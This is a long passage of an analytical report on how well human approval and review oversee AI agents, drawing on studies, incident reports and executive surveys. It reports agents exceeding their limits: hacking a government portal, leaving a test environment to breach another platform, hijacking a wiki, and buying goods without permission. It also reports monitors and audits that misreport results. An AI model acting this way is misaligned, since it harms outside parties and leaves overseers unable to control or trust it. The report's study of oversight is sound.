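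Interruptions are a poor measure of safety, though. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also can't prevent harm the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about approval requests over time. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

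### What a high approval rate can mean

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous actions. Suppose users approve 97% of 1,000 requests and reject the other 30. If only 30 requests were dangerous, users may have caught every one. But if 200 were dangerous, including the 30 rejected, users caught only 15% of them and approved the other 170.

An organisation can tell these cases apart by planting dangerous requests and counting how many of them people reject, and by auditing a random sample of the requests people approved. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

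The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. But if real users caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, they could approve 97% of all requests even when as many as 22% were dangerous (3/13.6). The true share is presumably far lower, since most requests are routine, but the approval rate is not enough to confirm this.

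Attentive people can also have a high approval rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for an overall approval rate of 73%. If only 1% of the actions had been excessive, the same decision rates would have produced an overall approval rate of about 94%.

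Their decisions also depended on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport without being asked to, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions.

Yan tried to reduce the number of prompts by having another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. The average number of prompts fell to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They mostly chose "ask me" as their rule, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

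### When the prompt hides the problem

Sometimes even a careful person cannot judge an action from the approval prompt. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary-looking name, but the file contains the raw invoices. The prompt describes only the last step, so the user cannot see that the agent went wrong earlier, when it made the file.

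In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using different approval prompts. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

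People using the linked display took about 17 seconds longer per decision than those with the ordinary prompt, and approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Half the requests in the study were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and people behaved the same way, preventing one unsafe action would take about an hour and a half of extra reading and lead people to refuse 19 more legitimate requests. That is a lot of extra reading and refused work to prevent a misdirected newsletter, but not to prevent a leak of patient records.

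### Asking more often about riskier actions

Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, asks for approval more often when an action seems risky. The paper on it, *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), began with a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check with them at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

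Hedwig first applies the user's fixed rules, such as never changing a certain folder. It then scores each action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig acts silently, acts and reports the action, or stops to ask.

The test of Hedwig used two small programming tasks with 11 write operations. Hedwig learned from the decisions of an invented cautious developer, and an AI judge decided that this developer would want to be asked about four of the operations. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, which had the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer who wanted no prompts, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never did. No real developers took part,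 and the test did not measure harm or time.

Letting software learn from past approvals could also backfire. If a tired developer approves five changes without reading them, the software will treat those approvals as a sign of trust and ask less often. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

### What the incidents show

Incident reports can show where review failed, but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, and 21 of its incidents come from Anthropic's own publications. METR cannot rule out much worse cases that companies did not report or notice. Lists of harmful incidents also leave out the harm that review prevented. At Anthropic, for example, auto mode flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

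In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian public could not review the incident until September, when the government revealed it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too.

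An agent asks its own operator for approval, not the owner of the system it is about to enter, so requiring approval before action would not have given Australian officials a say. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list would not have had one either. Approval protects outsiders only if the operator is willing to refuse actions that would harm them.

OpenAI has published accounts of other misbehaviour by its agents. In July, some of its agents left a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, CTech reports. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that both companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Probably no one approved the agents' actions beforehand, since operators have little reason to require approval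 for online actions they do not expect an agent to be able to take.

Outside scrutiny also came late when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after a Reuters report, and then said its disclosure practices "need to expand". Fortune (2026) notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days.

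Smaller incidents show how review can fail for individual users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, there was no review because the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not see the problem. Some reports fall into both groups. An agent can also skip review that the product is supposed to require. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction* (2025) records an agent that bought a dozen eggs without permission despite a safety protocol.

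*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform where failures were harder to see. The operator had no formal training in software engineering, so AI agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it. She tried new features on a private test site before approving their release. This worked well for anything she could see on the screen, but she had to rely on software reports to know whether backups and audits worked.

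Some of those reports were misleading. Several monitors confirmed that a step in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report left missing checks out of its pass rate, so if two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified normal work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

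The operator reviewed the work throughout but could not see these problems directly. She began causing failures on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. She also kept real data out of the agents' reach and continued to approve every change to the live platform. A single case cannot show how much harm these precautions prevented.

### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research organisation Data & Society, argues that companies often make users responsible for an agent's safety without giving them the means to ensure it. To oversee an agent, a person must be able to understand what it can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. An approval button gives them a chance to intervene but may do little to help with the other three. If something goes wrong, the person who clicked it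 can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

The healthcare operator had authority to stop any release but could not tell whether a backup worked. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training, authority and expertise, and insist on access to the agent's records after an incident. They base their argument on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and do not measure how often users get the blame or whether these remedies reduce harm.

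Reviewers sometimes approve dangerous actions even when they could have recognized and stopped them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that they had seen and could have rejected. It is reasonable to make a named person responsible for an approval when that person has the relevant facts. For example, someone approving a payment can quickly compare the amount and recipient with the invoice.

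### The case for approving irreversible actions

No published trial has measured how much real harm human approval prevents. The experiments described above used simulated actions. The closest evidence from real work is Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety system had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

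A proper trial of approval would have to be large. If one session in 1,000 caused serious harm and approval halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions with approval and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest AI companies have enough users to run such a trial.

Until then, an organisation can estimate how harmful an action must be for approval to be worth the labour. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests to do something irreversible are unauthorised, and that each decision takes 16 seconds. If people catch only 13.6% of the unauthorised requests, as Anthropic's testers did, preventing each unauthorised action takes about 3.3 hours of labour. Ignoring the wait for an answer, even inattentive approval would be worthwhile for a deletion that would take a day to repair.

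Adding human approval to an automatic check is harder to justify. In Anthropic's test, the testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, human approval would take about 80 hours of labour for each additional unauthorised action it prevented. That is far too much to prevent a $31 purchase, but could be reasonable to prevent the deletion of a company's main database.

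People might catch more risky actions if they saw fewer approval prompts. About 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with 72 in OpenAI's snapshot.

Users also know what they meant, whereas an automatic check has to infer it. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging whether the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

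## What executives and workers say in surveys

Pollsters have mostly asked how much of AI's work companies review, whether unreviewed AI has caused trouble, and whether oversight seems worthwhile. No survey appears to have asked executives for separate answers on how human review changed the accuracy, safety, labour cost and completion time of agents' work.

Executives are good sources on their company's rules and plans but much weaker sources on the effect of review. To judge that effect, they would need to know how many errors the reviewers missed and what would have happened without review, and few companies measure either.

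### Whether executives think oversight pays

Capgemini, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, has come closest to asking executives directly whether human oversight is worthwhile. Its research institute's *Rise of agentic AI* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,500 executives at large organisations in 14 countries. According to Sogeti (2025), a Capgemini subsidiary, nearly three quarters of them said the benefits of human oversight outweigh its costs, and 90% saw human involvement in AI workflows as "either positive or cost-neutral".

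Neither answer separates the four outcomes. An executive who thinks review prevents lawsuits but doubles the labour could agree that the benefits outweigh the costs, and so could one who thinks it saves labour. The 90% also includes anyone who thinks human involvement doesn't change costs.

Many of these executives had little experience with agents. Only 14% of their organisations used agents at partial or full scale, and another 23% were running pilots. If Capgemini asked the whole sample about oversight, at least about half of those who said it was worthwhile worked at organisations with no agents running, not even in a pilot.

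Capgemini also asked how organisations planned to reduce the risks of agents, and let executives choose three answers. Human oversight at critical points came first with 69%, ahead of "kill switches" that stop an unsafe agent (48%). The text beside the chart says 69% of organisations cited that oversight "mitigates the risks", although the question asked only about their plans. ITPro's *IT leaders don’t trust AI agents yet* similarly reports that 15% of business processes already run with at least semi-autonomous agents, but Capgemini's executives expected that figure in 12 months.

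When asked what would increase their trust, 52% of the 897 executives who did not trust agents chose demonstrated accuracy and reliability, and 36% chose human oversight with the power to intervene.

Deloitte (2026), another consultancy that advises on AI, surveyed 501 leaders in the United States who were involved in their organisation's plans for agents. Of these, 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. "Value" could mean fewer errors, lower costs or more sales, and working with agents includes much more than reviewing their work. Most respondents (61%) also expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, so at least 36% held both views.

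*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), an academic survey of firms, asked managers a more careful question. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it would be for a person to critically review AI results for a particular task, and 1,359 firms gave a usable answer. Because the question refers to one task, researchers can compare the answers for different kinds of work. But the answers measure how much managers value review, and a manager can value it highly without knowing whether it catches errors.

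### How much companies say they review

Zapier sells software that connects other programs and can pause automated work until a person approves it. In July 2026, it surveyed 518 American executives, and *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports the results. People approve every AI action they can feasibly review at 26% of the executives' companies, approve most actions at 29%, and step in only for high-stakes actions at 30%. The other 15% require no approval.

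These answers don't show what share of agents' actions people review. A company whose staff have time to check only one action in twenty could truthfully say that they approve everything they feasibly can. Zapier also surveyed only companies with a written AI policy and at least 100 employees, and these companies may be stricter than most.

Other surveys differ widely on how many companies let AI act without a person. *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026) covers a survey by TCS, an IT services company. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers two surveys by EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI governance. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make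 production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers a survey by the news site VentureBeat.

| Source | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets Magazine (TCS) | 1,333 senior leaders | Agents execute decisions without human approval | 10% |
| Gillespie (Zapier) | 518 US executives | AI tasks run with no human approval | 15% |
| Plumb (VentureBeat) | 140 readers and panel members | Some low-risk agents release changes without human review | 27% |
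| EconoTimes (EY, main survey) | 1,754 senior leaders | Agents can make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | Their AI can act on its own | Over half |
| EconoTimes (EY, US poll) | Agent users among 202 AI decision-makers | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% |

The wording of the questions explains much of the range. Suppose a company has a person approve every payment but lets one agent sort support requests unattended. Its chief executive would truthfully answer yes to the last question in the table and no to Zapier's. Quoting only the 10% or only the 85% can make companies look very cautious or very reckless.

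Zapier's questions about particular actions are easier to interpret. Among the executives, 79% would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 72% would let it schedule a meeting with someone outside the company. Fewer would let it post to the company's social media account (61%) or approve a budget item under $1,000 (60%). Most would therefore accept small budget decisions without a person involved, although Gillespie concludes that most executives want one involved once AI handles the budget.

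When companies decide which actions need approval, 66% consider regulation, 52% consider whether the action can be undone, and 49% consider its dollar value or business impact. About half therefore don't consider reversibility, even though approval before an action is most useful when the action can't be undone.

A company's policy may also differ from what its staff do. Another Zapier article reports that 79% of executives say employees work around their AI governance policies. Even when a policy requires human review, the reviewer may not have any real authority. HFS Research and Altimetrik, a technology-services company, surveyed 505 senior executives at large companies. HFS argues that reviewing an AI's outputs can provide only "a feeling of governance", and that a company also has to settle who is responsible for the AI's decisions and when a person should overrule them. Neither company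 is neutral, since both earn money advising businesses or building systems for them, but the distinction between review and governance matches the case of the healthcare operator who could stop any release but couldn't tell whether a backup worked.

### VentureBeat's 19-point drop in a month

VentureBeat asks organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let some changes go live after automatic tests alone, or are building systems to allow this within a year. The share that said yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

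VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and they chose to take part, so the drop between July and August could occur even if no company changed its mind. Suppose that 90% of software start-ups and 40% of banks would say yes in both months. If start-ups make up 70% of the July sample and 32% of the August sample, and banks make up the rest, the total falls from 75% to 56%.

VentureBeat found one difference between the samples. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the drop, because 88% of these decision-makers said yes in July, compared with 75% of all respondents, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall share slightly, to about 77%. Plumb also reports that the share of decision-makers saying yes fell from 88% to 61%, and treats this as evidence of a real shift within the surveyed organisations.

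The samples could still differ in other ways, such as industry or company size. The share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. So many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools in four weeks, so the August sample probably contained a different kind of company. In both months, about 30% of respondents expected their reliability spending to grow most in human review. If many more companies had decided to keep their reviewers, that share might have risen too.

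The 56% also combines current practice with plans. Only 32% of the organisations with agents already allowed unreviewed changes, and just for certain low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still building towards it and could still drop those plans.

Survey results also swing suddenly in the other direction. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Those percentages match 59 and 38 people out of 60, so the samples may have been small. Opinions may really have changed in both cases, since AI was changing quickly. Asking the same companies again is a more reliable way to find out. Capgemini rechecked its figures on agent adoption with 900 of its 1,500 respondents and got similar answers.

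### Reports of harm

In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives said their company had suffered negative consequences after using AI tools without human review. Of this group, 54% reported significant time spent correcting or redoing work, 39% reported lost or delayed revenue, and 36% reported legal, regulatory or compliance consequences. These groups make up about 21%, 15% and 14% of all 518 executives surveyed.

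Zapier published no comparable figure for reviewed work, so the 38% does not show how much harm review would have prevented. Reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed about half of agents' mistakes, so some of these companies would probably have had trouble even if a person had checked the work.

The share of companies with at least one problem is also a poor measure of how often problems happen. If one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a company that gives its agents 100 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of seeing a problem, while a company that gives equally reliable agents 5,000 tasks has a 99% chance. In EY's main survey, 99% of leaders reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. EY did not ask how serious the problems were.

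In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of organisations that test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. This is a reason not to rely on automatic tests alone, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught the same faults.

The Journal of Accountancy describes a survey of chief financial officers in which 86% said their finance team had come across inaccurate or invented data while using AI, and 55% mostly or completely trusted AI to deliver accurate data. At least 41% therefore trusted AI even though their team had found errors. These officers may trust it too much, or they may have good reason to think that errors are rare or that their staff will catch them.

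Zapier's oddest result is that 49% of executives at companies that had already had problems thought their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% at companies without problems. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers may approve bad work without reading it, or that companies that watch AI closely may notice more of its failures. Companies may also have added approvals after an incident, which their managers then resented. The survey didn't record whether the oversight or the problem came first, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

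Gillespie nevertheless claims that companies approving every feasible action spend more than those approving only high-stakes ones and get no better output. Zapier published no comparison of the two groups' output or spending. The earlier calculations show how the claim could be true, but it also suits a company that sells software for asking people to approve only selected actions.

### Reports of cost and delay

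Between April and June 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. IBM sells AI systems and software for governing them, so it could profit from persuading companies that their current controls are too slow.

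The 75% is the share of companies that reported delays, and it doesn't measure how long the delays lasted. A month's wait for lawyers to approve a new agent could count the same as an hour's wait for a manager to approve one of its actions. Only the second is a delay caused by human review as this reference uses the term. The figure therefore can't be converted into elapsed time per task, and it doesn't show whether the delays prevented worse problems.

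Training reviewers takes time too. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), 44% of organisations were prioritising training employees in overseeing agents or related skills. Few companies are likely to include those hours in the cost of checking a result.

### EY's link between controls and savings

EY's main survey, also carried out with Oxford Economics, seems to support the case for oversight. EY (2026) announced that organisations with connected controls on their agents are "more likely to report greater savings". EY counts controls as connected if an organisation can monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them. Only 6% of the 1,754 leaders surveyed, or roughly 105 people, said they had such controls.

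Of that group, 64% named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the others. The 25-point gap is too large to be explained by the group's small size. But as EconoTimes points out, the results don't show that the controls caused the savings.

Some organisations may have more experience with agents, which would make them more likely both to save money and to have good controls. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 organisations are experienced, and that 70% of them report savings as a leading benefit, compared with 33% of the other 800, whether or not they have controls. If 50 of the experienced organisations and 10 of the others have full controls, then savings will be a leading benefit for 64% of the organisations with full controls and 39% of those without. These percentages match EY's, even though controls have no effect on savings in this example.

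Savings could also lead to controls, if organisations spend some of the money they save with agents on monitoring. A leader who is enthusiastic about agents may overstate both. The question about leading benefits doesn't measure how much organisations saved, either. An organisation that saved $10,000 and gained nothing else could name savings as its leading benefit, while one that saved $10 million might name faster growth.

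EY's controls also differ from human review, because software can do much of the monitoring and recovery. Among organisations with the controls, 54% were willing to let agents act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of other organisations. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. If the controls save money, it may be partly because they let companies replace approval before action with monitoring and quick repairs, which would support having good controls but not adding approvals.

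A similar problem affects EY's figures on errors. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. But organisations can report only the incorrect actions they noticed, so one that missed its agents' worst mistakes could sincerely say it had stopped them all.

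A large company could test whether the controls save money by introducing them in a randomly chosen half of its departments, then comparing labour time and audited errors between the two halves a few months later.

### Executives and workers

Few surveys ask executives and their workers the same question. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports one that did, in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI more than themselves.

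A ratio like this doesn't show how common such trust is, because it would be two to one whether the shares were 60% and 30% or 4% and 2%. It also doesn't show which group is right. Workers may see more of an AI's mistakes because they correct them before the result reaches an executive. Workers may also have more reason to fear for their jobs, which could make them less willing to say they trust AI. Executives may use AI for different tasks, such as summarising a long report, where mistakes are harder to notice.

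Comparing answers from separate surveys is much riskier. In Zapier's survey, 49% of executives said they personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review. In CoworkerBench, the simulated working day described earlier, only 2 of 55 participants would have trusted an AI to do such a day's work unchecked. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone could trust AI with most decisions and still want a person to check a whole day's work.

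*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most of their organisations limited what agents could do on their own, and 82% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy and security. An executive who trusts AI with most decisions might share those worries, so the two surveys don't prove that developers are more cautious than executives.

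Sometimes executives answer on workers' behalf. Capgemini reports that 61% of organisations see growing anxiety among employees about what agents will do to their job prospects, but it surveyed directors and more senior executives, not the employees. Executives' answers about review could also miss what workers experience. An executive may know that someone checks every result but not that the reviewer has two minutes to do it. A more useful survey would ask the manager and the reviewer of the same agent how long a check takes, then compare both answers with the time the reviewer actually spends.

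## How expectations compare with measured results

Few researchers have asked people how much time AI would save them and then timed their work. The evaluation group METR did both in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, but they were slower.

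The AI models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show what current agents can do. The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured still matters, because most of the surveys in the previous section rely on people's own judgment of what AI does for them.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and could use AI on 136.

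On those 136 tasks, they could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

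These developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and they reported their working time accurately. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to their own reports and 25% according to the recordings. But they went wrong in comparing the time they had spent with the time the same task would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

The researchers also labelled what developers did in recordings of 44 tasks on which they could use AI. Developers spent about 9% of the time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by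 hand.

Review time alone does not explain the slowdown. In the 100-minute example, review took about 11 minutes (9% of 119), so the task would still have taken 108 minutes if checking had been instant. Checking and correcting the AI's work may have taken somewhat longer than this, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that time probably went on the AI's mistakes.

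Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on, and the developers were optimistic about it. Using AI was optional, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

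### Why the same data give 19% and 24%

Lijo re-analysed METR's public data in an October 2026 paper, which also supplied the example of the three-company brief. The slowdown across the same 246 tasks is 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average.

METR's 19% is an average of proportional changes in task time (a geometric mean), while the 24% is the change in total hours. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand, but with AI one takes 40 minutes and the other 90. The first takes two thirds as long and the second one and a half times as long, so the proportional changes cancel out and the average effect is zero. But the total rises from 120 minutes to 130, an increase of 8%. The 24% is higher than the 19% because times varied more when developers could use AI. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the 24%.

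Both figures are uncertain, mainly because only 16 people took part. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo used a method designed for small numbers of participants and got a range from a 0.2% saving to a 41.6% slowdown. For the 24%, the range is 0.4% to 53.2%. AI probably slowed these developers down, but the effect could have been tiny. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks.

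The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Suppose three tasks done by hand take 1, 2 and 3 hours, and three similar tasks done with AI take 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 hours. AI may have made every task slightly slower. Or it may have cut a 2-hour task to 1.1 hours and a 3-hour task to 2.1, but lengthened a 1-hour task to 3.1, in which case it helped on two of the three. For METR's trial, Lijo finds that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of tasks or as many as 82%.

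### METR's later measurements

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues describe a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so either group may have saved no time.

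METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time on 30 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 15%, but if developers hold back those 30 tasks, the measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

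The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found this much harder to believe a few months later, after better models had come out.

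Agents also made the work harder to time, because some developers worked on another task while an agent ran and found it hard to report how much time they had spent on each.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The survey also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

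The speed-up from AI can be larger than the gain in value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 120 hours by hand and the other 36 hours of work are unchanged, the academic has done 156 hours' worth of work in 40, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website, so the gain in value may be small.

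METR has doubts about the value figures too. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown, AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the respondents could have been right, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

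METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, people can correct for their optimism once they learn about it, although METR's staff may have corrected too far.

The newest measurement avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model, so participants could not hold back a task and did not have to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI model, this pilot measures the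 improvement from one model to the next, not the time saved compared with working unaided.

### What companies expected from agents

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, as reported in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2025). Among organisations that were using or piloting agents and had seen some benefit, gains in areas such as productivity and cost were smaller than expected. Even so, 72% of all respondents thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks, and 86% expected investment in agents to grow over the next two years.

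Lichtenberg does not give the size of the shortfall. The comparison leaves out organisations that saw no benefit, so the average shortfall was probably greater. The "realised" gains are the leaders' own estimates, so the survey compares what leaders hoped for with what they later believed. Both can be wrong, as they were for METR's developers. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. Its report attributes the shortfall to weak foundations such as poor data, and recommends connecting company systems as Workato's products do.

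Expectations may be too high partly because sellers advertise their most flattering numbers. OpenAI's hundredfold speed-up fell to between 1.1 and 3.6 times once human review was included, and Upwork's "up to 70%" increase was a rise of 14 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) found similar gaps in medicine. Microsoft advertised that its AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, saved clinicians five minutes per patient. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, those with the scribe spent 1.7% less time on notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rival scribe cut the time by 9.5%.

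The trial was a harsh test of the scribes, because physicians used them in only about a third of visits. Microsoft's figure also covered more of the clinician's work than writing notes. But physicians in another study had been spending only 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation, so saving five minutes would have eliminated nearly all of that time. They saved about 46 seconds, and did more work on patient records outside office hours.

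Lobentanzer sensibly warns that such gaps arise partly because forecasts leave out the time people spend checking, but also attributes METR's slowdown to reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code. METR's recordings don't establish this, since the developers spent only 9% of their time checking and several other causes contributed to the slowdown.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

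People easily notice when an agent produces a draft in four minutes that would take an hour by hand, but they may never add up the short stretches they spend checking its work. In a survey of technical staff reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% mentioned the effort of checking AI output, and some said that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the AI saved. Yet people who named a drawback of using AI did not rate their overall productivity any lower than others did.

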